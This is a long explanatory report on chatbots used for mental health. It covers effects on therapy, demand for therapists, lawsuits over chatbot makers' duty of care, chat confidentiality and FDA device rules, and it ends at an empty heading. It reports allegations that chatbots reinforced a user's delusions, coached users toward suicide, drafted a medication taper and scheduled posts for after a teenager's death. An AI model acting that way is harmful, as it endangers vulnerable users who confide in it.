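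### How hidden use can affect treatment

A chatbot can undo a therapist's work without giving obviously bad advice. For example, a therapist might ask a man with panic attacks to stay in the supermarket until the panic passes, so that he learns it does pass. When his heart starts racing there, he messages ChatGPT, which suggests stepping outside and breathing slowly. He leaves and feels better. The following week he tells his therapist that he couldn't manage the exercise, and the therapist, unaware of the message, decides it was too hard and slows the treatment down.

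Reassurance causes a similar problem in obsessive-compulsive disorder. In exposure and response prevention, a standard treatment, a patient might touch a door handle and then not wash, check or ask anyone whether it was safe. The anxiety tends to fade with practice, and the patient learns that the ritual was unnecessary. Therapists often ask the patient's family to stop giving reassurance, but they can't plan for a chatbot they don't know about. In a 2025 Guardian article archived as News Sniffer's *‘Sliding into an abyss’*, Hamilton Morrin of King's College London argues that chatbots undermine this treatment because they offer reassurance at any hour, which relieves distress for the moment but "perpetuates the cycle". However, models did fairly well with simulated reassurance-seekers in the safety tests described earlier, at least over ten exchanges.

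Hidden chatbot use can also complicate a diagnosis. In *AI in Therapy* (2025), from the NCPS, a professional body for counselors, British counselors report that some clients arrive having used ChatGPT to diagnose themselves. A woman convinced she has ADHD may tell a psychiatrist about lost keys and missed deadlines but not that she sleeps four hours a night. If she says the idea came from a chatbot, the psychiatrist can ask what she told it and what it left out.

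Clients share some of these worries. In the European survey, 69% feared that AI reinforces their thinking instead of challenging it. One client in Portugal took comfort in unloading thoughts onto a chatbot but found it easy to get stuck going over them repeatedly, a habit typical of depression.

However, chatbots may make some sessions better. In the platform's 2025 survey, 52.4% of clients had used AI for purposes such as reflecting, keeping a journal or preparing between sessions. A client who has already worked out what upset her may get to the point sooner when she sees her therapist. *Relational Mediators* (Quan, Li and colleagues, 2025) draws on interviews with 12 therapists and 12 clients from marginalized groups in China to propose future chatbots that would help clients put feelings into words and carry a subject over from one session to the next. The study did not measure whether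 this design works.

Some of the benefit depends on clients telling their therapists about their chatbot use. In Michigan Public's *'How are you using AI?' Your therapist should ask you that question* (2026), a researcher named Saba says these conversations, if clients share them, are "potentially a treasure trove of information" about what is troubling them. A therapist might learn, for instance, that a man has discussed his marriage with a chatbot every night for a month but never raised it with his wife.

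So far, nearly all of this is inferred from how therapy works. Kahlon and colleagues cite a review of ten studies on how language models affect communication between doctors and patients. Only two of the studies measured trust, and none tracked it over the long term. Nobody knows whether clients who hide their chatbot use recover more slowly than those who mention it.

### Has demand for therapists changed?

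Demand for a public therapy service could fall for some time before its staff noticed. For example, a clinic that can treat 1,000 people a month but receives 1,200 referrals adds 200 people to its waiting list each month. If chatbots keep 100 people away, the list still grows by 100, and the therapists are as busy as before. England's public therapy program already has a large backlog, so its therapists would probably stay busy even if chatbots had drawn many people away. Therapists in private practice have less of a backlog and would see empty appointments sooner.

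Surveys of the public provide only limited evidence. *Six in 10 people use AI for mental health advice* (Kitson, 2026) reports an insurer's finding that 61% of people surveyed in Ireland had used AI for mental health advice, while 45% had visited a professional. "Advice" could be a single question about sleep, so these figures don't show that chatbots have overtaken therapists. Many people may have done both, and at least 6% must have, since the two figures add up to 106%.

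A survey commissioned by the British mental health charity Mind (2026) gives more direct evidence. It asked people who had used a chatbot instead of formal support, such as a family doctor or counseling, why they had done so. About 31% preferred AI, 18% could not get formal support, and 11% said the support on offer did not meet their needs. The first group seems to have chosen a chatbot over formal support, and the second to have used one for lack of it. But the two are hard to separate, because someone facing a four-month wait might say they prefer the chatbot. As with Ueda's survey of weekly users, these answers can't show how many appointments therapists lost.

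Before 2026, Mind had received no safeguarding concerns about AI, meaning reports that someone may be at risk of harm. Since January, nearly 10% of all the safeguarding concerns reported to it have involved AI, though growing awareness of the subject may have contributed to the increase.

Companies that sell human therapy have started to respond. Grow Therapy (2026) warns that most of the AI tools clients use between sessions lack access to their history and are not connected to the rest of their care. Rula's *Addressing client AI use in therapy* tells therapists that they can discuss a client's use of AI without approving of it. BetterHelp's *Why People Are Using AI for Mental Health* concedes that a two-week wait does not help someone awake at 2 a.m. worrying about money.

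All three firms benefit if clients conclude that a chatbot is not enough, and their statistics need checking. Grow Therapy says nearly half of American adults who use chatbots do so for mental health needs. This appears to be Sentio's figure, which applied only to people with a mental health condition.

Forecasts of AI's effect on therapists are easier to find than measurements, and the forecasts cited here don't show that demand has already changed. In a 2026 survey by NCPS, 53.1% of its members thought AI was likely to affect their practice in some way, which could mean losing clients or just getting help with their notes. Among American psychologists, 24% expected that patients would one day prefer therapy chatbots to human professionals. L.E.K. Consulting's *When AI Enters the Therapy Room* (2026) describes an overnight move to fully autonomous AI therapy as unlikely.

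### Would chatbots create a two-tier system?

Critics fear that cheap chatbots will make it easier to leave human care underfunded. Where waiting lists are long, many people might cope, or seem to, with a free chatbot, and some of them would leave the list or never join it. With a shorter list and fewer complaints from voters and patients, a government or insurer might then pay for fewer therapists. People with money would still see human therapists while everyone else got software, which is the two-tier system that Refoua and colleagues warn about.

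Vecchione and colleagues add that people without other support cannot easily refuse the risks. They call this a structurally unfair trade-off, because these users, lacking anything better, accept a product that its maker has optimized to keep them engaged.

Chatbot use among well-off people and people in therapy doesn't refute this argument, because the tiers would differ in whether people have anything besides the chatbot. The argument's weaker step is its political prediction that a shorter waiting list would lead to a smaller budget. A health ministry might just as well keep the budget the same and treat the remaining patients sooner.

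Defenders of chatbots expect them to reduce the load on mental health services. If people with mild problems can manage with a chatbot, therapists have more time for people with severe ones. A chatbot's suggestion may also lead some users to get help. According to the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *Winter 2026 Bulletin* (2026), panelist Kleinman argued that AI could strengthen community health systems if professionals supervised its use, for example in taking histories or deciding who needs care first. Kleinman did not want it to substitute for care, and thought it should not be used at all with people who have chronic psychotic disorders.

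That argument is about supervised tools and is much weaker for general assistants. No clinic decides who relies on ChatGPT and who comes in. People with suicidal thoughts are overrepresented among the heaviest users, so the people who stay away from clinics may not be the ones with mild problems. The trial of Wysa with people waiting for NHS therapy suggests that even a health service that chooses both the chatbot and the patients may gain little.

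The evidence on whether chatbots lead people into treatment is mixed. Many users in KFF's poll followed up with a professional, though not necessarily because of the chatbot. Students who used the therapy chatbot Kai became less likely to say they intended to seek traditional therapy.

### What data would decide between them

A fall in referrals would fit both arguments. Suppose a service provides 10,000 courses of therapy a year, averaging 8.6 sessions each, and 1,000 people with mild depression now use a chatbot instead. If the service keeps its budget, it could use the 8,600 freed sessions to double the length of treatment for 1,000 people with severe depression. If the funder cuts the budget by a tenth, those people get no extra sessions. To distinguish between the arguments, researchers would have to track budgets and the care of patients with severe problems, as well as referrals.

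| Measure | If chatbots weaken human care | If chatbots relieve it |
|---|---|---|
| Referrals for mild problems | Fall | Fall |
| Referrals for severe problems | Fall, or come later in the illness | Hold steady or rise |
| Therapy budget and staff | Shrink | Hold steady |
| Wait for people with severe problems | Same or longer | Shorter |

Average symptom scores at the first appointment would be misleading here. If people with mild problems stop coming, the average PHQ-9 score rises even if nobody is sicker or has waited longer. Researchers should instead count the people who arrive with severe symptoms and ask how long they have had them.

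Researchers would also need to separate the effect of chatbots from everything else that changes budgets and waiting lists. They could compare districts where chatbot use grew quickly with similar districts where it grew slowly, after checking that referrals in both had followed similar trends beforehand. Clinics could help by asking every new patient whether they had used a chatbot for the problem and whether it had led them to come earlier or later. Those answers would leave out people who never came, so researchers would also have to survey the general public and ask permission to link the responses to health records.

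## Do chatbot makers owe these users a duty of care?

Chatbot makers probably owe these users a duty of care, but most likely only the ordinary duty to take reasonable care that a product doesn't endanger its users, not everything a therapist owes a patient. No American court appears to have decided the question for a general assistant. In 2025, a federal judge in Florida let a negligence claim against the maker of a companion chatbot go forward, and the parties then settled. By December 2026, OpenAI faced 33 coordinated suits in San Francisco, where the two sides were still arguing about which law applies.

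### How a negligence claim works

Negligence is the area of law that makes people pay for harm they cause by being careless. Imagine that the uninsured line cook from earlier tells a general assistant for several weeks that he wants to die. One night it helps him write a farewell note, and he attempts suicide and survives with lasting injuries. To win a negligence suit against the maker, he would have to prove four things:

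1. Duty: the maker had a legal obligation to take reasonable care not to harm users like him.
2. Breach: the maker fell short of the standard of care, for example by releasing a model that it knew would help with such notes.
3. Causation: he would not have made the attempt without that failure, and the link between the two is close enough to make it fair to hold the maker responsible.
4. Damage: he suffered a kind of harm that the law compensates, such as physical injury.

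A judge decides whether a duty exists, and a jury usually decides the rest. If a judge rules that a maker owes its users a duty, the plaintiff must still prove most of the case.

The care has to be reasonable, not perfect. American judges sometimes explain this with a formula from Learned Hand, a federal appeals judge, who wrote in 1947 that leaving out a precaution is careless if

cost of the precaution < probability of the harm × size of the harm

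Suppose that checking long conversations for signs of suicidal intent would cost $30 million a year and prevent five deaths a year, and that a jury would value each death at $10 million. Skipping the check would be careless, because the expected harm of $50 million exceeds the cost of the check. Courts seldom do this arithmetic with real figures. The comparison should also count against the check any help that users lose, for instance because it interrupts conversations that were doing them good.

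### Negligence and product liability

Most of the families suing chatbot makers also rely on product liability, the law on defective products. Under its strict form, unlike in negligence, a maker can be liable for a defect even if it took every reasonable precaution. According to *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026), the parents of a teenager who died argue in *Raine v. OpenAI* that ChatGPT was not as safe as an ordinary customer would expect.

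Strict liability developed around goods such as cars and ladders, and recent suits against AI companies try to extend such traditional theories to a new technology, according to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). OpenAI argues that ChatGPT is a service, which would exempt it from strict liability, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). The families reply that choices such as putting emotional intimacy ahead of safety are design defects.

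Negligence law covers services as well as products, so this dispute matters less for the duty of care than it might seem. If OpenAI wins it, the families lose the claims that don't require proof of carelessness, but they can still try to prove negligence.

### What the courts have decided

*Garcia v. Character Technologies* came closest to answering the question. Megan Garcia sued after her 14-year-old son killed himself. He had been talking to a *Game of Thrones* character on Character.AI, which is an app for chatting with invented personalities, not a general assistant or a therapy chatbot. On May 21, 2025, Judge Anne Conway refused to dismiss most of the claims against the company, its founders and Google. Bloomberg Law's *Google, Chatbot Maker to Face Bulk of Suit Over Teen Suicide* (2025) reports that she let the wrongful death and deceptive trade practices claims proceed but dismissed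 a claim for intentional infliction of emotional distress.

According to the legal blog AI Laws, Conway decided whether there was a duty by asking whether the companies had created a foreseeable "zone of risk". She held that Garcia had properly alleged one, writing that the companies "created a foreseeable risk of harm" by releasing the app to the public and were in a position to control that risk. Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide* also quotes her as treating the app as a product, but only for claims about defects in the app "rather than ideas or expressions within the app".

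At that stage a judge assumes the plaintiff's allegations are true, so the ruling established only that such a suit could proceed. The parties settled before the court reached the merits, as Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos Can Navigate Product Liability Claims* notes. One Florida trial judge's decision also doesn't bind the courts in California, where most of the suits against OpenAI are.

*Raine v. OpenAI* is the leading case about a general assistant. Adam Raine, 16, died by suicide in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents sued OpenAI that August. Their law firm, Edelson PC, describes the case as the first wrongful death suit against the company. The parents claim wrongful death, strict product liability and negligence, and allege that ChatGPT became their son's "confidant and therapist", according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen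 Who Died by Suicide*. They also argue that OpenAI could have stopped the conversations, since it already blocked requests for copyrighted material. OpenAI denied responsibility in a court filing that November, arguing that Adam had broken its terms of use and that ChatGPT had urged him to seek help more than 100 times.

In February 2026, the San Francisco court grouped Raine with eleven other cases. The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) describes eight of them, drawing on the motion that led to the order. Five of those eight concern the deaths of people aged 16, 17, 23, 26 and 48, so protections for teenagers would not have covered the three adults. Other suits come from users who survived, including Mariah Hill and Garrett Works, who sued in October 2026. Their lawyers at Tech Justice Law (2026) allege that months of conversations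 brought on psychosis and say that both are recovering.

In *Lyons v. OpenAI*, a federal wrongful death case, Judge Seeborg refused to wait for a related case in state court. One of his reasons, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted*, was that a failure to warn depends on which risks the company knew about, and those may differ between self-harm and harm to others. Google faces what appears to be the first wrongful death suit over Gemini, according to Bloomberg Law's *Google Gemini Accused of Coaching Florida Man to Suicide*.

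| Case | Main claims | Latest known position |
|---|---|---|
| Garcia v. Character Technologies | Negligence, product liability, wrongful death, deceptive practices | Settled after most claims survived a motion to dismiss |
| Raine v. OpenAI and 32 coordinated suits | Product liability, negligence, wrongful death | Pending before Judge Ethan Schulman, with no known ruling on duty |
| Lyons v. OpenAI | Wrongful death | Judge refused in April 2026 to pause or dismiss it |
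| Gavalas v. Google | Wrongful death | Filed, with Google pointing to Gemini's hotline referrals |
| Nine states against OpenAI | Misleading claims about safety, children's data | Filed in June and October 2026 |

### Why a maker might owe a duty

Makers know that people use general assistants this way. OpenAI publishes estimates of how many users show signs of suicidal planning each week, and both OpenAI and Anthropic test their models on such conversations, so neither could plausibly claim they didn't expect this use. California law also generally requires everyone to take ordinary care not to injure others, and a court needs a good policy reason to make an exception.

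American law doesn't generally require anyone to rescue a stranger, so whether a maker owes a duty of care depends largely on whether its chatbot made things worse or merely failed to help. If a user mentions wanting to die and the chatbot changes the subject, that looks like a failure to rescue.

The allegations of Michael Lines, a 34-year-old Californian with bipolar disorder, go much further. According to Tech Justice Law's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026), he told ChatGPT in March 2025 that he believed he was "the son of man" but worried that he was "in a crazy delusion". It allegedly replied that he might have a divine calling and that doubt was part of the journey. His lawyers allege that it later encouraged him on the day of his suicide attempt, which he survived. These allegations are one side's selections from a long record. If a jury accepts them, OpenAI's product added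 to the danger rather than just failing to reduce it.

Lines also accuses OpenAI of "negligent undertaking", a claim based on the rule that someone with no duty to help can acquire one by starting to help. A driver may legally pass a man who has collapsed by the road. But if she picks him up and then leaves him somewhere more remote, she can be liable, because others who might have stopped can no longer reach him. Similarly, a chatbot that promises to be there for a user might lead him to confide in it instead of calling his sister. A user who sues would usually have to prove that the offer of help increased his risk or that he relied on it.

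### The arguments against

A therapist and a patient both know what they are entering into, but OpenAI never agreed to treat anyone. That is a good reason not to hold a general assistant to a therapist's standard of care, but it doesn't justify rejecting an ordinary duty of care, which carmakers owe even to drivers they have never met. Some plaintiffs want more than that. The family of Zane Shamblin, who died at 23, alleges that ChatGPT effectively practices psychotherapy without a license, according to the law firm McGuireWoods (2025).

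Makers can also point to terms of use stating that the product is not therapy and that people rely on it at their own risk. Such terms weaken any claim that the maker misled the user, and adults can sign away some negligence claims. But California courts refuse to enforce some waivers that affect the public interest, and minors can usually cancel a contract. A term that forbids using the product for self-harm is also some evidence that the maker expected people to use it that way.

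Causation is probably the hardest thing to prove. Courts have traditionally treated suicide as the person's own act, not as the legal result of someone else's carelessness. They make exceptions, for example when a hospital has charge of a patient it knows is suicidal. In the Gemini case, Google replied that the chatbot had told Jonathan Gavalas it was AI and had referred him to a crisis hotline many times. His father alleges that the chatbot also coached Gavalas toward suicide. A jury might have to decide how much difference each part of the conversation made.

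Statistics would help a plaintiff only if the effect were large, because a civil claim has to be more likely true than not. Suppose that among 100,000 similar people, 10 would attempt suicide without a chatbot and 15 do so with one, and that the chatbot prevents no attempts. The chance that it caused any particular attempt is

(15 − 10) ÷ 15 = 33%

A chatbot would have to more than double the number of suicide attempts among its users to be the cause of more than half of them. Nobody knows the real numbers, so families rely on the transcripts for evidence about one person's decisions.

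Companies also argue that the First Amendment protects what a chatbot writes. Character Technologies told the Florida court that this defense had defeated similar suits over other media for decades. Conway was "not prepared to hold" that a language model's output is speech. *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*, from the free speech organization FIRE, calls her analysis cursory. *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, on the law professor Eric Goldman's blog, suggests that early wins like Garcia's may give plaintiffs false hope.

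A federal court in California considered school districts' claims against social media companies in its *MDL 3047 First Order re School District Complaint*. The court called negligence "a flexible mechanism" for dealing with new ways of causing harm, but it limited the claims because of the First Amendment and Section 230, a law that shields online services from liability for what other people post. Section 230 may protect chatbot makers less, because their own models write the replies.

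The speech defense is strongest when a family objects to ideas the chatbot expressed. Charbel Habib of Lebanon alleges that ChatGPT led his 15-year-old son Mathias, who died in April 2026, into "dark philosophical statements" and romanticized the deaths of ancient Stoics. A court would probably protect a book that did the same. But Habib also alleges that ChatGPT went along with Mathias's request to schedule social media posts for after his death, which looks much more like a failed safeguard than an idea.

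Finally, liability could lead makers to stop their chatbots from talking to people in distress. Take the earlier example of a chatbot that prevents 100 suicide attempts a month and causes 50. Families can sue the maker over the 50, but nobody pays it for preventing the 100. The maker's safest legal strategy would be to have the chatbot end every conversation that mentions suicide, which would lead to 50 more attempts a month overall. The line cook would lose more from this than the teacher, who can call her therapist. Courts could reduce the risk by comparing a chatbot with a realistic safer design, instead of with one that never fails, and by accepting that an abrupt refusal can be careless too.

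### What a therapist owes, and what a maker could owe

A therapist's duties come from professional codes, licensing rules and negligence law. The main ones are to be competent, keep confidences, assess risk, act when someone is in danger and not abandon a patient. Some of these duties would fit the maker of a general assistant much better than others.

Competence means working as skillfully as a reasonable member of the profession and referring patients whose problems are beyond one's training. A maker could owe a version of this, such as testing each model before release on the mental health conversations it knows people will have, including long ones, and correcting the faults it finds. Some replies would be careless even without a clinical standard. For example, any sensible friend would hesitate to tell a man who fears he is delusional that he may have a divine calling.

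Medical instructions call for more caution. The parents of a woman with epilepsy allege that ChatGPT designed a schedule for tapering off the medication that was keeping her alive, according to Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*. A maker could reasonably train its assistant to explain why stopping such medication suddenly or without supervision is dangerous, leave the schedule to a doctor, and help the user prepare for the appointment.

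A therapist who hears "I can't do this anymore" asks the questions described earlier to assess the risk. A maker could design a general assistant to ask them too, and to look for warning signs across a whole conversation, since a question about bridges is more worrying if the user mentioned wanting to die an hour earlier. But the maker could hardly owe a duty to detect what a user never typed.

In *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976), the California Supreme Court held that a therapist who knows, or should know, that a patient poses a serious threat to someone must take reasonable steps to protect that person. The duty comes from the therapist's relationship with the patient. In a suit over the 2025 shooting at Florida State University, OpenAI argues that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT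 Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*.

That argument is harder to make once the company's staff have noticed a threat. Victims of a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, Canada, allege that OpenAI's safety team recommended referring the attacker's account to the authorities and that public relations officials overruled the team. OPB's *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (2026) reports that OpenAI disputes their account of its decisions. Edelson PC, which represents the victims, says that OpenAI has acknowledged it did not alert the police and that its chief executive, Sam Altman, has apologized.

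When users are a danger only to themselves, a maker could give a helpline number, withhold anything that would assist an attempt and alert someone the user has chosen in advance. A duty to call the police would be much harder to justify. In the invented example from earlier, OpenAI's software flagged about 1.16 million people in a week, about 800,000 of them wrongly. If a trained reviewer spent five minutes on each, OpenAI would need about 2,400 full-time reviewers. A company of its size could probably afford them, but they would still make mistakes, and a police visit can frighten or endanger someone who only wanted to talk.

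Therapists have a duty not to abandon patients, so a therapist who ends treatment should normally prepare the patient and suggest someone else. A chatbot maker does something similar to ending treatment when it retires a model that people rely on, suspends an account or cuts off a conversation. It could give users notice before retiring a model, and direct them to other help when it suspends an account or cuts off a conversation.

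This duty conflicts with what some plaintiffs want. The Raine and Habib families fault OpenAI for letting dangerous conversations continue, while users in the interviews described earlier felt rejected when a chatbot gave them a safety message at their lowest point. A maker could largely meet both demands by having the chatbot refuse the dangerous request but keep talking to the person.

### Chat records are not confidential

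Therapists must keep what patients tell them secret, with limited exceptions such as serious danger. Patients can also usually keep these conversations out of court under a legal privilege, which the US Supreme Court recognized for federal cases in *Jaffee v. Redmond* (1996). No equivalent privilege covers conversations with a chatbot. HIPAA, the federal health privacy law, binds health care providers, insurers and their contractors, so it normally doesn't apply to what someone types into ChatGPT at home.

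Some of the 21 Americans whom Kwesi and colleagues interviewed wrongly believed that HIPAA or similar rules protected their chats as they would a talk with a therapist. The researchers concluded that people mistook the chatbot's humanlike empathy for humanlike accountability. Participants also tended to regard emotional disclosures as less sensitive than financial details or their location.

Courts can order a company to hand over users' chats. A woman sued OpenAI because she feared that her ex-boyfriend, recently released from a mental health facility, would use ChatGPT to plan violence against her. The judge ordered OpenAI to give her lawyers his chat logs, according to Bloomberg Law's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says*. The order may well have been right, given the danger she described, but his conversations with a therapist would have had much stronger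 protection. Deleting a chat doesn't guarantee its privacy either. In a copyright case brought by The New York Times, a federal court made OpenAI keep even deleted conversations for several months in 2025.

Altman has said that conversations with AI should be protected the way conversations with a therapist are. Only lawmakers or courts could create such a privilege, but makers could meet other parts of a duty of confidentiality now. They could limit which employees can read chats, delete chats when asked, and get clear consent before using them for training or advertising. Garcia (2025) told a Senate committee that a chatbot's memory "captures a psychiatric profile of our kids". For now, Refoua and colleagues advise users to assume that nothing they type is confidential and to leave out real names and identifying details.

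Stronger confidentiality would make it harder to alert anyone when a user is in danger. A therapist who knows the patient can weigh that conflict case by case, but a maker has to set a rule for hundreds of millions of users it doesn't know. Asking users in advance whom to contact, and when, avoids part of the problem because they will have agreed to the disclosure.

### What professional bodies ask for, and what makers promise

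In a November 2025 health advisory, the American Psychological Association warned people not to rely on chatbots and wellness apps for psychological treatment. It called for laws to stop chatbots from posing as licensed professionals. It also asked developers to prevent unhealthy dependence, protect users' data and build in special safeguards for children and other vulnerable people. It didn't ask them to turn general assistants into therapists. A court could require most of the precautions it requested from developers under an ordinary duty of care.

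Makers say they already do much of this. On the day the Raines sued, OpenAI said in a post that ChatGPT refers suicidal users to helplines, and admitted that its safeguards could weaken in long conversations. It has since introduced parental controls, which can notify a parent if a teenager seems to be in acute distress, and a system that estimates users' ages. It has also promised to alert a trusted contact when an adult may be in danger. In *Our statement on the Gavalas lawsuit*, Google says it works with mental health professionals on safeguards that guide distressed Gemini users to professional support, but concedes that AI models "are not perfect". Anthropic limits its Claude app to adults and shows the helpline banner described earlier.

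These promises could make a maker liable even if it owes users no duty of care. Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, and eight state attorneys general filed coordinated suits in October. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that the main charge is that OpenAI called its products safe without good grounds, particularly to parents. The states' examples include products failing to discourage suicide and encouraging delusions. The states also object to the app's age ratings of 12+ and 13+ and to safeguards that users can easily get around.

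The Federal Trade Commission could bring similar cases. A lawyer quoted in ABA Journal's *Generative artificial intelligence developers face lawsuits over user suicides* says the agency's power over unfair and deceptive practices may extend to AI tools that mislead or emotionally exploit users.

A state that sues over misleading claims generally doesn't have to prove that ChatGPT caused a particular death, which is the families' biggest difficulty. But this liability depends on what a company has said about its product, so a maker could reduce it either by making the product safer or by promising less.

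## Is a general assistant used as therapy a medical device?

A general assistant is probably not a medical device in the United States, Britain or the European Union, even if millions of people use it as therapy. In all three, a product's status depends mainly on its intended purpose, meaning the use its maker claims for it. A company that offers a chatbot for writing, planning and everyday questions, and never claims that it treats anything, can stay outside device law. If the company sold the same chatbot as a treatment for depression, the chatbot would be a medical device and the company would need evidence that it works.

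### How intended purpose decides

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices in the United States. The FDA's *Executive Summary for the Digital Health Advisory Committee Meeting* (2025) sets out the statutory definition, which covers articles "intended for use in the diagnosis of disease or other conditions", or in curing, mitigating, treating or preventing disease, and articles intended to affect the structure or functions of the body. Because the definition depends on intended use, a flat wooden stick is a device when sold to doctors for holding down tongues but not when sold for making ice pops.

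Whether a chatbot is a medical device depends on what the company intends it for, not on what the user intends. The FDA can infer the company's intent from what it says about the product and how it designs and distributes it, so a disclaimer doesn't settle the matter. In July 2025, the agency warned Whoop, which makes fitness bands, that its blood pressure feature was an unauthorized medical device, although Whoop called it a wellness feature. Six months later, the FDA revised its policy to let some wristbands estimate blood pressure for wellness purposes, provided the readings are validated and the company makes no medical claims.

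The FDA could try to apply similar reasoning to general assistants. OpenAI knows that people in crisis use ChatGPT, and it has worked with clinicians on ChatGPT's replies to them. In January 2026, it launched ChatGPT Health, a section of the app where people can connect their medical records, but said it was not for diagnosis or treatment.

But a maker can know how people use its product without intending that use. Under the FDA's rule on intended use, an authorized device doesn't gain a new intended use just because its maker knows that health professionals use it for something else. The rule doesn't address members of the public using an unauthorized chatbot, so the agency may have some room to argue that knowledge is enough in that case. Treating safety work as proof of medical intent would be unwise, though, because a maker could then protect itself by removing its crisis safeguards.

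### One chatbot, described three ways

Suppose a company is choosing how to describe its chatbot. The model, instructions and replies are the same whichever description it chooses.

| The maker's description | Likely US status | Evidence the FDA would expect |
|---|---|---|
| "An assistant for writing, planning and everyday questions" | Not a device | None |
| "Helps you relax and manage stress" | General wellness product, not a device | None |
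| "Treats major depression in adults" | Medical device, probably Class II (moderate risk) | A controlled trial, a safety plan and monitoring after release |

The FDA does not have to review the chatbot before it goes on sale. The wellness claim still has to be truthful, because the Federal Trade Commission can act against companies that advertise health benefits without good evidence.

The FDA's usual route for low- and moderate-risk devices requires the maker to show that its product is as safe and effective as a similar one already on the market. A chatbot marketed to treat depression by itself has no close match. The FDA has authorized software that delivers behavioral therapy, but as an addition to ordinary care under a professional's supervision. The chatbot would more likely need a De Novo request, the route for new kinds of device with low to moderate risk. If the FDA judged the risk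 to be high, the maker would need premarket approval, the strictest route.

The maker would also need a much better trial than most of those described earlier. Because many people in mental health studies improve on a placebo, the FDA usually looks for a sham control, a version that resembles the product in everything except the part that is supposed to help. For an 80% chance of detecting an effect, a simple trial needs roughly

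people per group = 16 ÷ *d*²

In the rough calculation earlier, allowing for the placebo effect reduced ChatGPT's effect on depression from 0.44 to 0.16. A trial with two equal groups would need about 166 people in total to detect the larger effect against no treatment, but about 1,250 to detect the smaller one against a sham.

### The wellness policy and its limits

In December 2016, Congress removed software for a healthy lifestyle from the definition of a device, provided the software is unrelated to diagnosing, treating or preventing a disease. The FDA's *General Wellness* policy, revised on January 6, 2026, explains how the agency applies that exclusion. Makers may claim that their software promotes relaxation, manages stress, improves sleep or boosts self-esteem, but not that it helps treat an anxiety disorder.

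One of the FDA's examples of an acceptable claim is for software that tracks sleep, work and exercise, which "as part of a healthy lifestyle, may help living well with anxiety". A company can therefore mention anxiety as long as it claims only to support healthy habits, not to treat the condition.

The policy covers only low-risk products. A product doesn't qualify if it is invasive or implanted, or if its technology could endanger people without specific regulatory controls. The FDA's examples of such technology include lasers, sunlamps and electrical stimulation of the brain. A chatbot that encourages a delusion could also endanger someone, but the FDA gives no example of harm caused by conversation.

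Even if the FDA decided that a stress-management chatbot was too risky for the policy, the chatbot might still not be a device, because Congress's exclusion depends on the software's purpose, not its risk. Congress let the FDA regulate some other kinds of excluded software as devices if they prove dangerous, but not this kind.

The 2026 revision did little to settle the status of chatbots. Covington's *FDA Issues Revised Guidance on General Wellness Products* (2026), a law firm analysis, says the revision may benefit some wearables and sensor-based products but also creates new ambiguities. Honigman's *FDA’s Recent Updates to General Wellness and Clinical Decision Support Policies*, also from a law firm, disputes that the changes amount to large-scale deregulation.

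Under the revised policy, a product is not a wellness product if its labeling, advertising, interface or functionality refers to specific diseases or includes guidance meant to direct medical treatment. This passage comes just after one about sensors, so it may not be meant to cover chatbots. If it is, a stress-management chatbot could lose its wellness status by answering a question about bipolar disorder. Developers can script an app to avoid naming any illness, but a language model will usually discuss whatever the user brings up.

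A middle category of software counts as a device, but the FDA chooses not to regulate it because the risk is low. The agency's example is an app that offers people with a psychiatric diagnosis a "skill of the day" to use when their anxiety rises. Being in this category or having wellness status doesn't mean that the FDA has found a product safe or effective.

### What the FDA's advisers discussed

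The FDA's Digital Health Advisory Committee met on November 6, 2025 to discuss generative AI devices for mental health. According to the FDA's *Digital Health Advisory Committee (DHAC) Meeting Brief Summary* (2025), the chair, Ami Bhatt, said at the start that the meeting would not focus on broadly available AI tools. This left the products most people use largely outside its scope.

The committee considered a hypothetical therapy chatbot instead. A doctor would prescribe it to an adult with major depression who had refused ordinary therapy, and the patient would use it alone at home. Members saw benefits, such as quicker access to help in rural areas, but worried about missed signs of danger, invented advice and changes in the model's behavior over time.

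The FDA's digital health advisers wanted stronger evidence than most chatbot trials provide. According to the FDA's *24 Hour Summary of the Digital Health Advisory Committee* (2025), members thought that waitlists might not be ideal control groups and that participants should resemble real patients. They wanted researchers to count the warning signs a chatbot missed. They also wanted a clinician to examine each patient before prescribing a chatbot, partly to look for physical causes of the symptoms, and to agree on a plan in case the patient got worse.

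The FDA then asked about versions with less and less supervision:

| Version of the chatbot | The committee's view |
|---|---|
| Prescribed by a clinician for depression | Could widen access, but needs strong trials and monitoring |
| Sold without a prescription to people already diagnosed | Higher risk, perhaps acceptable for mild depression |
| Diagnoses and treats depression without a clinician | Substantially higher risk, since current AI can't reliably rule out other causes or detect suicidal thoughts |
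| Diagnoses and treats several conditions related to sadness | The highest risk of all |

The version that worried the committee most is the closest to how some people already use ChatGPT. A person who feels low can ask it what is wrong and what to do about it, without having a diagnosis or seeing a clinician. The important legal difference is that the hypothetical company claims its chatbot can diagnose and treat people, while OpenAI does not. The committee was not asked to rate the risk of a product that does much the same but whose maker doesn't make that claim.

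Some of the public speakers raised that problem anyway. William Agnew and Desmond Ong, both academic researchers, urged the FDA to act on deceptive claims and to support stronger oversight of language models that people use for mental health. Diana Zuckerman, who heads a health research center, argued that the distinction between wellness tools and mental health devices is flawed because a vulnerable user can quickly go from a mild problem to a crisis.

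Thomas Hull of Slingshot AI, the maker of Ash, took the other side. He described Ash as support for stress and relationship problems and asked the committee to affirm that such products can remain low-risk wellness tools. Yet the study of Ash described earlier evaluated it largely by how far users' depression scores fell. That doesn't prove that Slingshot sells Ash as a treatment, but it shows that the same product can look like either a wellness tool or a treatment, depending on the setting.

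### What the FDA has done since

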